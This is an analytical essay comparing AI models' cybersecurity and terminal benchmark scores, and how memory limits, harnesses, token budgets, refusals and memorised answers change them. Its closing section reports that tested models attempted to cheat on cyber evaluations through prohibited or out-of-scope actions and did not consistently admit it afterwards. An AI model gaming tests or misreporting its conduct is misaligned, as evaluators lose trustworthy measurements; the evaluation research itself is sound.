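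### One model across the tests

A single model's scores can vary widely across security benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 93% on CVE-Bench, 83.6% on CyberGym, and about 70% on ExploitBench. On ExploitGym, it lists the model at 25% when the agent has two hours and 35% when it has six. Agarwal and Jain compiled published scores and ran no tests themselves.

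OpenAI's own figures are close where they exist. Its launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports 73.5% on ExploitBench and, on ExploitGym, 24.9% in two hours and 33.7% in six. OpenAI shows its CVE-Bench results in a chart and says only that the GPT-5.6 models do slightly better than earlier ones. Neither the announcement nor the system card lists a CyberGym score, so the 83.6% figure for that benchmark is less certain. It is at least plausible, since Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports 81.8% for the older GPT-5.5.

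Scores generally fall as the tests demand more control over the target. Sol does very well on CTF puzzles and straightforward web flaws, and well at making programs fail. It succeeds much less often at turning a failure into a complete exploit. ExploitBench appears to break this pattern only because it gives partial credit.

SEC-Bench Pro doesn't require an exploit, and ExploitGym reveals the flaw in advance. CVE-Bench requires both discovery and exploitation, but its flaws are relatively simple. Multiplying Sol's discovery score by its exploitation score wouldn't reliably estimate how often it could do both, because the benchmarks use different flaws and the flaws that are easiest to find may also be the easiest to exploit.

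If the tests differed only in difficulty, a single number might still be enough, because a stronger model would do better on all of them. The launch figures allow a rough check of whether this is true. Terra and Luna are cheaper versions of GPT-5.6.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 87.4% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| OpenAI's CTF set | 96.7% | 91.8% | 85.2% | 88.1% |
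| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 57.7% | 48.9% | 45.8% |
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 52.9% | 33.2% | 47.9% |

Sol ranks first and Terra second on every test, which suggests that some general ability contributes to all the scores. However, the two models are almost level on Terminal-Bench but 20.6 points apart on ExploitBench, a gap that the terminal scores alone gave little reason to expect.

GPT-5.5 is well ahead of Luna on ExploitBench but 3.1 points behind it on SEC-Bench Pro. This could mean that Luna is relatively better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but the gap on SEC-Bench Pro is too small to be sure. Neowin also reports a SEC-Bench Pro score of 63.1% for GPT-5.5, which would put it far ahead of Luna.

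A 17-point difference for the same model on the same named benchmark is reason for caution when comparing scores. GPT-5.5's ExploitGym score also varies, from 15.1% in OpenAI's July figures to 25.95% in Neowin's June report. Changes in the benchmark version, time limit or computing budget could produce such differences. OpenAI's summary table lists Sol's six-hour ExploitGym score next to GPT-5.5's two-hour score, which makes the improvement look larger than it does under the same time limit.

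OpenAI's system card includes results from Irregular that show a similar spread within one set of tests. Sol averaged 98% on simulated network attacks, 91% on vulnerability research and exploitation, and 56% on avoiding detection. Most of the benchmarks here don't test whether a model can avoid detection.

The age of the flaws may also affect scores. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a perfect score on ExploitBench for the company's next flagship model, also called GPT-6 Astra, and an improved 78.5% for Sol. Because the models might have seen these older flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% in a run less constrained by the step limit.

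The newer test is also harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. It gives credit only when the agent can run code of its choice, its targets include official Chrome releases, and some of the flaws may not allow a full exploit. A fair test of memorization would score old and new flaws the same way. Astra's large lead over Sol on the new flaws is more informative because both models faced the same recent material, and it suggests a real improvement in exploit development.

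## Whether general and cyber scores rise together

If hacking skill is a by-product of general skill, general and cyber scores should rise together, and in published data they mostly do. But almost every AI score has risen over the past few years, so two scores can rise together even if neither ability depends on the other.

### Agreement between benchmarks

Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. Across 17 benchmarks, the median Spearman correlation between pairs was 0.73. Unrelated rankings would have a correlation of about 0.

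Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (Its description of the method mentions 15 benchmarks and swaps these two medians, apparently by mistake.) A model's rank in one subject therefore predicts its rank in another nearly as well as it predicts its rank on a second test of the same subject. If security behaved like the other subjects, a terminal score would be a fairly good guide to hacking ability. Epoch AI had no security category, so this is an extrapolation.

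Release dates probably account for much of the agreement between benchmarks, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything and some of the benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025. If two benchmarks each correlated at 0.85 with release date and were otherwise unrelated, they would still correlate with each other at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, almost exactly Epoch AI's median correlation. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem but doesn't adjust its correlations for it.

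A shared trend in general and cyber scores over time helps predict whether next year's models will be better at hacking, but it doesn't show which of two models released in the same month is the better hacker.

Some of the correlations are also imprecise, because Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to nearly 1. The median over many pairs is more precise, but a precise estimate for a single pair, such as one terminal benchmark and one security benchmark, would require many more models.

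### Models with both kinds of score

Four OpenAI models have published scores on both Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ExploitBench, the exploit-development test that gives partial credit, so a small direct comparison is possible.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.7% | 17.3% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.4% | 21.5% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% | 73.5% |
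| GPT-6 Astra | – | 58.2% | 100% |

The four models rank in the same order in every column. Two unrelated rankings would match only one time in 24. But Luna and Terra are cheaper versions of Sol, and Astra is its successor, so the models differ in general strength and age. Either difference could produce this order, even if terminal skill itself had no effect on hacking.

The table also suggests that a hard terminal benchmark is a better guide to ExploitBench results than an easy one. Sol and Terra were almost level on version 2.1, but Sol led by 15.8 points on version 4.0. Sol's odds were 1.1 times Terra's on version 2.1, 2.2 times on version 4.0 and 2.5 times on ExploitBench. The pattern is weaker for Terra and Luna. Terra's odds were 1.3 times Luna's on version 4.0 but 2.3 times on ExploitBench, so even the harder terminal test was a poor predictor of that gap.

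Astra also outperformed Sol in a simulated attack on a whole network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Astra solved the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run, and Sol never solved it.

All four models come from one company, which probably makes the pattern look more consistent than it is. When Chu and colleagues compared eight models from several developers on two sets of terminal tasks, the scores correlated at only 0.20. If scores on two terminal benchmarks can correlate that weakly, scores on a terminal benchmark and a security benchmark could too.

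### A single scale for capability

Few models are tested on every benchmark, and old benchmarks eventually saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses both problems by placing models on one scale. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks and works out how hard each one is using models tested on more than one benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula that links a model's place on the scale to its scores:

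expected score = σ(slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and it depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If a model has a capability of 160 and the benchmark has a difficulty of 150, the expected score is σ(1), or 73%, with a slope of 0.1 and σ(3), or 95%, with a slope of 0.3.

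Epoch AI chooses the values that bring the expected scores closest to the actual ones. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model can earn a high value by scoring well on hard benchmarks, even if it has no results on easy ones.

The same method can produce an index for a single subject. Epoch AI keeps the difficulty and slope of each benchmark fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from its scores in that subject alone, mathematics for example. A model with a mathematics value of 160 and a general value of 155 does as well at mathematics as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general value of 160.

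### What the Cyber ECI found

In June 2026, Epoch AI used a modified version of this method to build a Cyber ECI from about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. They include Cybench, CVE-Bench and ExploitGym. Another, NL2Bash, tests whether a model can turn ordinary-language instructions into terminal commands, so a small part of the cyber index is plain terminal work. Epoch AI has since expanded the index to 34 cyber benchmarks.

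Scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, though the size of its lead is quite uncertain (90% interval of 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (90% interval of 1 to 5 months).

The lead also depends on which version of Mythos Preview is being compared. An early version was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave to partner organisations in April was much stronger. Some sceptics who saw no difference between the two companies' models were looking at results for the early version, and others relied on benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated. Much of the improvement showed up on newer or harder tests, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's cyber ranges.

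These results are the main evidence of a clear advance in exploit development. For vulnerability discovery, Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But part of that rise may be due to extra spending on the search, since Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits.

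The widely used program curl allows a rough comparison between Mythos Preview and earlier AI tools, because its maintainers had already scanned it with several of them. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This one result isn't conclusive, because curl had been heavily inspected and may have had few flaws left to find. Epoch AI thinks the model's clearer advantages are in judging how serious a flaw is and in raising fewer false alarms. Skill at exploitation helps reduce false alarms, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

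The Cyber ECI can't show whether cyber skill has grown as fast as general skill over the long run, because Epoch AI scales each subject's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. It can, however, show a sudden jump in one subject. A model that jumped ahead in cyber while staying on trend in other subjects would be evidence for a separate cyber ability. Epoch AI's June analysis compared Mythos Preview only with the cyber trend, so it doesn't show whether any jump was specific to cyber.

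### One axis behind many security tests

If most security tests measure the same underlying strength, a general score might predict them all reasonably well. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, using ten models and 48,662 questions from eight security benchmarks. The questions fell into 23 tasks, such as rating the severity of a flaw or identifying the group behind an attack. Using principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation, they found that one component accounted for 95.25% of the variation. They conclude that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones along a single axis instead of measuring distinct security skills.

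These tasks test knowledge and analysis, and none involves hacking, so the result doesn't show that exploit development lies on the same axis. The models also ranged from small ones with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, and such a wide range was likely to produce a broad division between strong and weak models.

The arrangement of the data also affects what the analysis shows. The paper describes a table with 23 tasks and ten models, standardised by column. If each column held one model's scores, the analysis would show that the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. Support for a single security ability would require a different finding, that models which do well on one task also tend to do well on the others.

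The rankings agree less than one would expect from the 95% figure. Two benchmarks both ask models to rate the severity of flaws, but their rankings of the ten models had a Kendall correlation of 0.29. Ignoring ties, this means they agreed on the order of about 64% of pairs of models, compared with 50% by chance. For identifying attackers, the correlation was 0.24.

Berriche and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to scoring. For example, one benchmark gave models so little room to answer that every request to GPT-5.4 failed. The model scored 0.3%, but 81.4% with a slightly larger allowance. When the researchers standardised the testing procedure, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. A weak correlation between a terminal score and a security score could therefore come from faulty scoring as easily as from a real difference in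 skill.

Even a real common factor in benchmark scores may reflect model size more than any particular skill. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied results from a public leaderboard. A standard statistical method produced one dominant factor, which appeared to stand in for model size. When Kearns used a method that accounted for size separately, that factor disappeared and the fit to the data improved.

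Larger models may do better at both terminal work and hacking, which would produce a strong correlation between the two. But a developer could train a small model intensively on terminal tasks and raise its terminal score without giving it the hacking ability that usually accompanies such a score. The correlation could therefore mislead in cases like Pi and colleagues' small model, which overtook a much larger one on Terminal-Bench after this kind of training.

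### How time horizons work

Growth over time offers another way to compare general and cyber ability. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability. The measure comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from the task's length:

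P(success) = σ(a × (log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and a determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one for the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of benchmark difficulty. When t equals h, the chance of success is σ(0), or 50%.

The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. An 80% chance of success requires a × (log h − log t) to equal about 1.39. If the logarithms are to base 2, each unit of log h − log t is one doubling of task length. With a = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 1.39 ÷ 0.6 = 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, or about one-fifth as long. A model with a 50% horizon of 80 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

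A horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. Even at a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary from task to task. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

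### Doubling times for software and cyber tasks

AISI calculates cyber horizons from its "narrow cyber suite". The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, using skills such as reverse engineering and attacks on websites. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over time.

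In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, at 80% reliability. The revised estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI also used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks over about the same period. At these rates, horizons would grow almost sixfold in a year for cyber tasks and about sevenfold for software tasks.

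The similarity is partly to be expected, because METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks as well as software engineering and machine learning tasks. Some of what AISI labels software progress is therefore progress on security.

An earlier independent study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), also included terminal work. It applied METR's method to five sets of tasks that would take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. The shortest tasks, from NL2Bash and a new set called CyBashBench, were terminal work that takes less than a minute. The longer ones were capture-the-flag challenges, including those in Cybench. Peters found that the best models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take an expert six minutes, and that this time horizon doubled about every five months.

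The terminal tasks strongly influenced the early part of this trend. Two of the oldest models could only continue a piece of text, so Peters gave them zero on every capture-the-flag challenge without running them, and their horizons depended entirely on the short command-line tasks. The trend therefore starts as a measure of terminal skill and becomes a measure of hacking skill as the models improve. It is poor evidence that the two abilities grow together, because the method assumes they belong on one scale.

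The six-minute horizon was about a tenth of METR's figure for software, a gap equivalent to about 17 months of progress at a doubling time of five months. Part of this gap may come from the human times. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) used the fastest team's time in the original competition for Cybench tasks, which makes them look shorter than they would be for a typical expert. Peters estimated most of the other times with help from AI, and also lists the single attempt at each task as a limitation.

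A later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of about three hours. Both were above the trend lines, according to *Import AI 452*. This study also used NL2Bash, so it doesn't fully separate terminal skill from hacking either.

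The table compares these estimates with METR's original one for software, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts at around seven months.

| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original | Mainly software | 2019–2025 | About 7 months |
| Peters | Cyber and terminal commands | 2019–2025 | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber and terminal commands | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
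| Lyptus Research | Cyber and terminal commands | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| AISI, from METR's results | Mainly software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

Progress has sped up in both fields. Excluding Peters' rougher estimate, cyber horizons have grown somewhat more slowly than software horizons over both the longer and the shorter period, but the choice of tasks and models could explain differences this small. Testing conditions matter at least as much. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex a larger token budget for the tasks it had failed, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress.

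### When models outgrow the test

Later results can be checked against AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months. In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching 8 hours would require a 30-fold increase, or 4.9 doublings, which would take about 23 months at that rate.

Mythos Preview arrived six to seven months after Sonnet 4.5. If the trend had held, the horizon would have been around 40 to 45 minutes by then. But AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six, and at the sixth too when AISI removed the token limit.

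This is strong evidence that both models had moved well beyond the trend, but it doesn't determine either model's horizon. A model that could reliably solve 80% of all security tasks of this length would solve all six in a random sample about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Even a model with a true rate of 61% would do so about one time in 20. Repeated attempts don't help much, because they test the same six tasks.

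The estimate also has no upper limit. To locate a horizon, testers need tasks long enough for the model to start failing, and AISI's longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview's horizon could be a little above that or many times longer. AISI also has few records of how long people took on the six tasks, so the task lengths are uncertain.

METR has the same problem with software. Its January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. It later warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) described the abilities of public models as getting harder to measure. Estimating a newer doubling time for cyber tasks would require longer tasks. AISI has said it can't tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 mark a faster trend or a single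 jump.

### The by-product view

Anthropic describes hacking skill as a by-product of general improvement. After testing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI also suggested that offensive skill may be emerging from broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026).

AISI's reason was that a second developer had reached the same level within weeks. On its expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The whole suite has 95 tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Even on all 95 tasks, a score of 70% would have a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the two models were effectively level. If Anthropic had relied on unusual security training, a rival would have been less likely to match it so soon.

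However, both companies could have trained their models on security at the same time. Each has an interest in selling tools that find and repair flaws, and neither publishes enough about its training data for outsiders to rule out such training. Similar scores show that the ability wasn't limited to one developer's models, but not how the models acquired it.

A better test would be to check whether models that are ahead of the trend in general ability are ahead in cyber ability by a similar amount. This would remove the growth that all models share. Mythos Preview gives a little support for a link between the two, though one model is far too few for a correlation. When AISI included it in the software trend, the doubling time fell from 4.2 to 4.0 months, so the model was ahead on software as well as on security. GPT-5.5 would have been a second case, but METR had published no horizon for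 it.

Under the ECI formula, steady growth in general ability can produce a sudden rise in scores, so the sudden advance in exploit development can fit the by-product view even though general ability has grown more steadily. For example, a model whose capability is 20 points below the difficulty of a security benchmark with a slope of 0.2 has an expected score of 2%. A gain of 10 points in capability raises the score to 12%, and another 10 points raise it to 50%. On a terminal benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty equal to the model's starting capability, the same two gains raise the score from 50% to 88% and then to 98%. The second gain therefore adds 38 percentage points to the security score but only 10 to the terminal score.

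For the same reason, scores on an almost saturated terminal benchmark could give no warning of a large change in hacking ability, even if both depended on one general ability. This also makes the by-product view hard to refute with scores alone, because it is compatible with both gradual and sudden improvement.

Specialised training would provide a clearer test. If security training raised cyber scores much more than terminal scores, the general ability would be only part of the explanation. The four security-specialised models that Berriche and colleagues tested don't settle this. All four fell by three to seven places on one benchmark once the researchers standardised the procedure, which suggests that flawed scoring had inflated their rankings. But three of the four had only 8 billion parameters, so their small size may have lowered their scores more than the training raised them.

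Detailed records of attacks could reveal whether models fail for lack of security knowledge or for lack of general skill. In AISI's tests on simulated networks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the model's progress alone whether the next step required more security skill than it had, or whether it could no longer plan and carry on over such a long task. If the problem was planning and persistence, a terminal benchmark with long tasks would test the ability the model lacked.

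## Test conditions that raise or lower a score

An agent may fail a task because it lacks the skill, because it ran out of memory, time or tokens, or because it refused to try. It may also pass because it already knew the answer. Testers can change these conditions without changing the model, and doing so sometimes shifts the score by more than the gap between leading models.

### Memory and time limits

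When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own system, the scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, its system and the leaderboard's enforced resource limits differently. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded its memory allowance, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed theirs briefly.

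Anthropic then tested one Claude model, always with the same harness, under six resource settings from the strict limit to no limit. The infrastructure error rate fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The score rose by 6 points in total. It hardly changed up to the threefold setting, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Between that setting and no limit, it rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, about 2 points of that gain must have come from solutions that need generous resources.

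A tight memory limit can also favour one AI model over another. In one task that requires fitting a statistical model to data, some AI models start by installing a large set of standard packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others do the mathematics from scratch and avoid the problem.

The effect of extra memory depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard leads under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis reported 67.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Snorkel AI reported 64.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. By that rule, the scores are too close to rank the two models.

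Terminal-Bench reviewers found that agents were failing some version 3.0 tasks only because the budget was too small. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the limits. It ran the tasks with far more resources than they should need, then chose limits high enough not to affect the results.

Fable 5's score rose from 33.8% on version 3.0 to 44.5% on version 4.0, and the removal of eight tasks explains only part of the increase. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 40 attempts at those tasks, removing them would have raised its score only to 37.9% (125 successes in 330 attempts instead of 370). At least 6.6 points must therefore come from looser limits, repaired tasks, fewer errors or chance. Grok 4.5's score fell between the same two versions.

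Timeouts are now rare, and Terminal-Bench reports that most remaining errors are refusals or replies that exceed the maximum length. Claude Sonnet 5 had particular trouble with the length limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The team had not turned on a setting for longer replies, which might have helped.

### Harness and token budget

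The harness can affect a score more than the choice between two leading models. In Terminal-Bench 2.1 results that Snorkel AI published, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 79.1% with OpenAI's harness and 68.5% with Terminus 2. Fable 5's score varied less, from 83.1% with Anthropic's harness to 80.4% with Terminus 2.

The choice of harness can also affect token use per solved task much more than the success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares three harnesses, each running the same two models on 50 terminal tasks. For a given model, the success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A harness that uses many tokens may not lower the score if the token budget is large, but with a small budget the agent could run out before it finishes.

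AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable and to be able to calculate a time horizon. Without the cap, recent models succeed too often on the narrow cyber suite for AISI to calculate one. AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple harness understate what models can do.

A cap of 2.5 million tokens greatly understates what frontier models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the frontier's 80% time horizon at roughly 2 hours under that cap and 14 hours with 50 million tokens. AISI had earlier said its longest task was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. The cap also makes progress look slower. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months under the cap, they would double about every 2.9 months with the larger budget.

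A token cap lowers scores most on long tasks, because they need more tokens. AISI examined the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. It found that the tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to tᵇ, where t is the time a human expert needs and b is between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A whole intrusion takes longer than an isolated puzzle, so a cap that is high enough for puzzles could stop a model from completing an intrusion that it could finish with more tokens.

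A larger token budget can raise a score for little money. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with Irregular, reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and every run cost less than $60. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains become steadily more expensive. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar pattern on simulated networks.

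Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost should fall at first as the token budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. An attacker who pays for computing would want to set the budget near the point where the cost per success is lowest.

Terminal scores also depend on the token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to 10 million tokens per attempt on 86 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores were still rising at ten times the usual budget. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% across these tasks and a set of software problems.

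McFadyen and colleagues also let agents submit an answer, learn whether it was right, and try again, which raised scores on every benchmark they examined. An intruder often finds out whether an attempt has worked, so in this respect their test may be closer to a real attack than one that allows a single answer. But each failed attempt on a real system could alert a defender, and the test doesn't penalize failed attempts.

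A lower spending limit reduces some models' scores much more than others'. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) ran agents on Cybench with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, then recounted the results as if the limit had been $0.80. The lower limit cut Claude Opus 4.8's score from 74.4% to 55.6% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 86.3% to 76.1%, but GPT-5.5's only from 94.0% to 91.5%. GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.8 therefore grew from about 20 points at the higher limit to about 36 at the lower one.

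The number of attempts per task also matters. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. Scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, so one model could lead another by 2 or 3 points by chance.

### Refusals

Cyber safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, can make a capable model look incapable. Kassianik and colleagues gave each model 117 attempts at Cybench challenges and counted refusals as failures. Fable 5 refused all 117 and scored zero, although it was one of the two best models on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and earned 88.4% of the points on a defensive test in the same study.

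Refusals also reversed the ranking of the three GPT-5.6 models. Kassianik and colleagues retested them after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, a check that can affect how readily a model helps with security work.

| Model | Attempts refused | Score | Solved among attempts not refused | Score after verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 11 of 11 | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 77 of 78 | 85.5% |
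| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 93 of 107 | 72.6% |

Sol initially ranked last, but it solved all 11 of the challenges it did not refuse. The refused challenges may have been harder, so this result doesn't show that Sol could have solved all 117. After verification, the models ranked in the same order as in OpenAI's own tests.

Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the change to verification alone. The second set of runs took place later, and OpenAI could have altered its systems in the meantime. Luna's score fell by 7 points, and all three models did worse on the defensive test, where none had refused anything in the first set of runs.

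Refusals also lower scores on general terminal benchmarks, though by less. Terminal-Bench 3.0 included two tasks that the team later dropped because models refused them. A model that always refused both would lose up to 2.7 points. Removing such tasks makes general comparisons fairer, but it may make the benchmark less informative about hacking, because the tasks that models refuse are probably among those closest to security work.

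Testers often ask for a version of the model with fewer safeguards to learn what could happen if the safeguards failed. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models with some safety filters disabled and with open internet access. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently one without the usual restrictions.

A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user can get the model to do, but little about what a user with special access could do. For an open-weight model, the score without safeguards is usually more relevant, because anyone can modify the model and its developer cannot control how people run it.

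### Known answers and cheating

A model can score well by remembering answers from its training data. Kassianik and colleagues tested for this with the defensive benchmark, Boss of the SOC, a public contest in which players investigate a simulated intrusion by searching security logs. They gave models the questions but no logs or tools. GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points, Sol 50.5% and Opus 4.8 50.0%, while Terra, Fable 5 and Luna earned between 13% and 19%.

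Some answers may be easy to guess, but the low scores of the other three models suggest that guessing does not account for most of the points. Sol and Fable 5 scored similarly with the full set of tools, at 91.4% and 88.4%, but Fable 5's result is a better sign of investigative skill because it earned so little without the evidence.

Agents with internet access can also find answers during a test. The Terminal-Bench team allows internet access but tells agents not to look for solutions, an instruction it calls "surprisingly effective". The team removed two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions were public. It also adds marker text to tasks so that developers can keep them out of training data.

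Hamin and Edelman, of the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguish between cheating by finding information that reveals a solution and cheating by exploiting a gap in the scoring. They used an AI tool to search the centre's past test records for both. Cheating produced a successful result in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs and at least 4.8% of runs on the centre's internal version of CVE-Bench, though the search could have missed cases. These figures also leave out some successes that involve no cheating but don't demonstrate an attack, such as when an agent comes across an exposed flag.

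Models try to cheat more often than these rates suggest. Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat in some cyber tests, meaning it took a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the differences among the OpenAI models could be chance.

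AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. It cannot rely on models to report their own cheating, because when it asked them about their attempts, they did not consistently admit to cheating and described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

The way evaluators score cheating can change a result by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual practice. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR excluded those attempts, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

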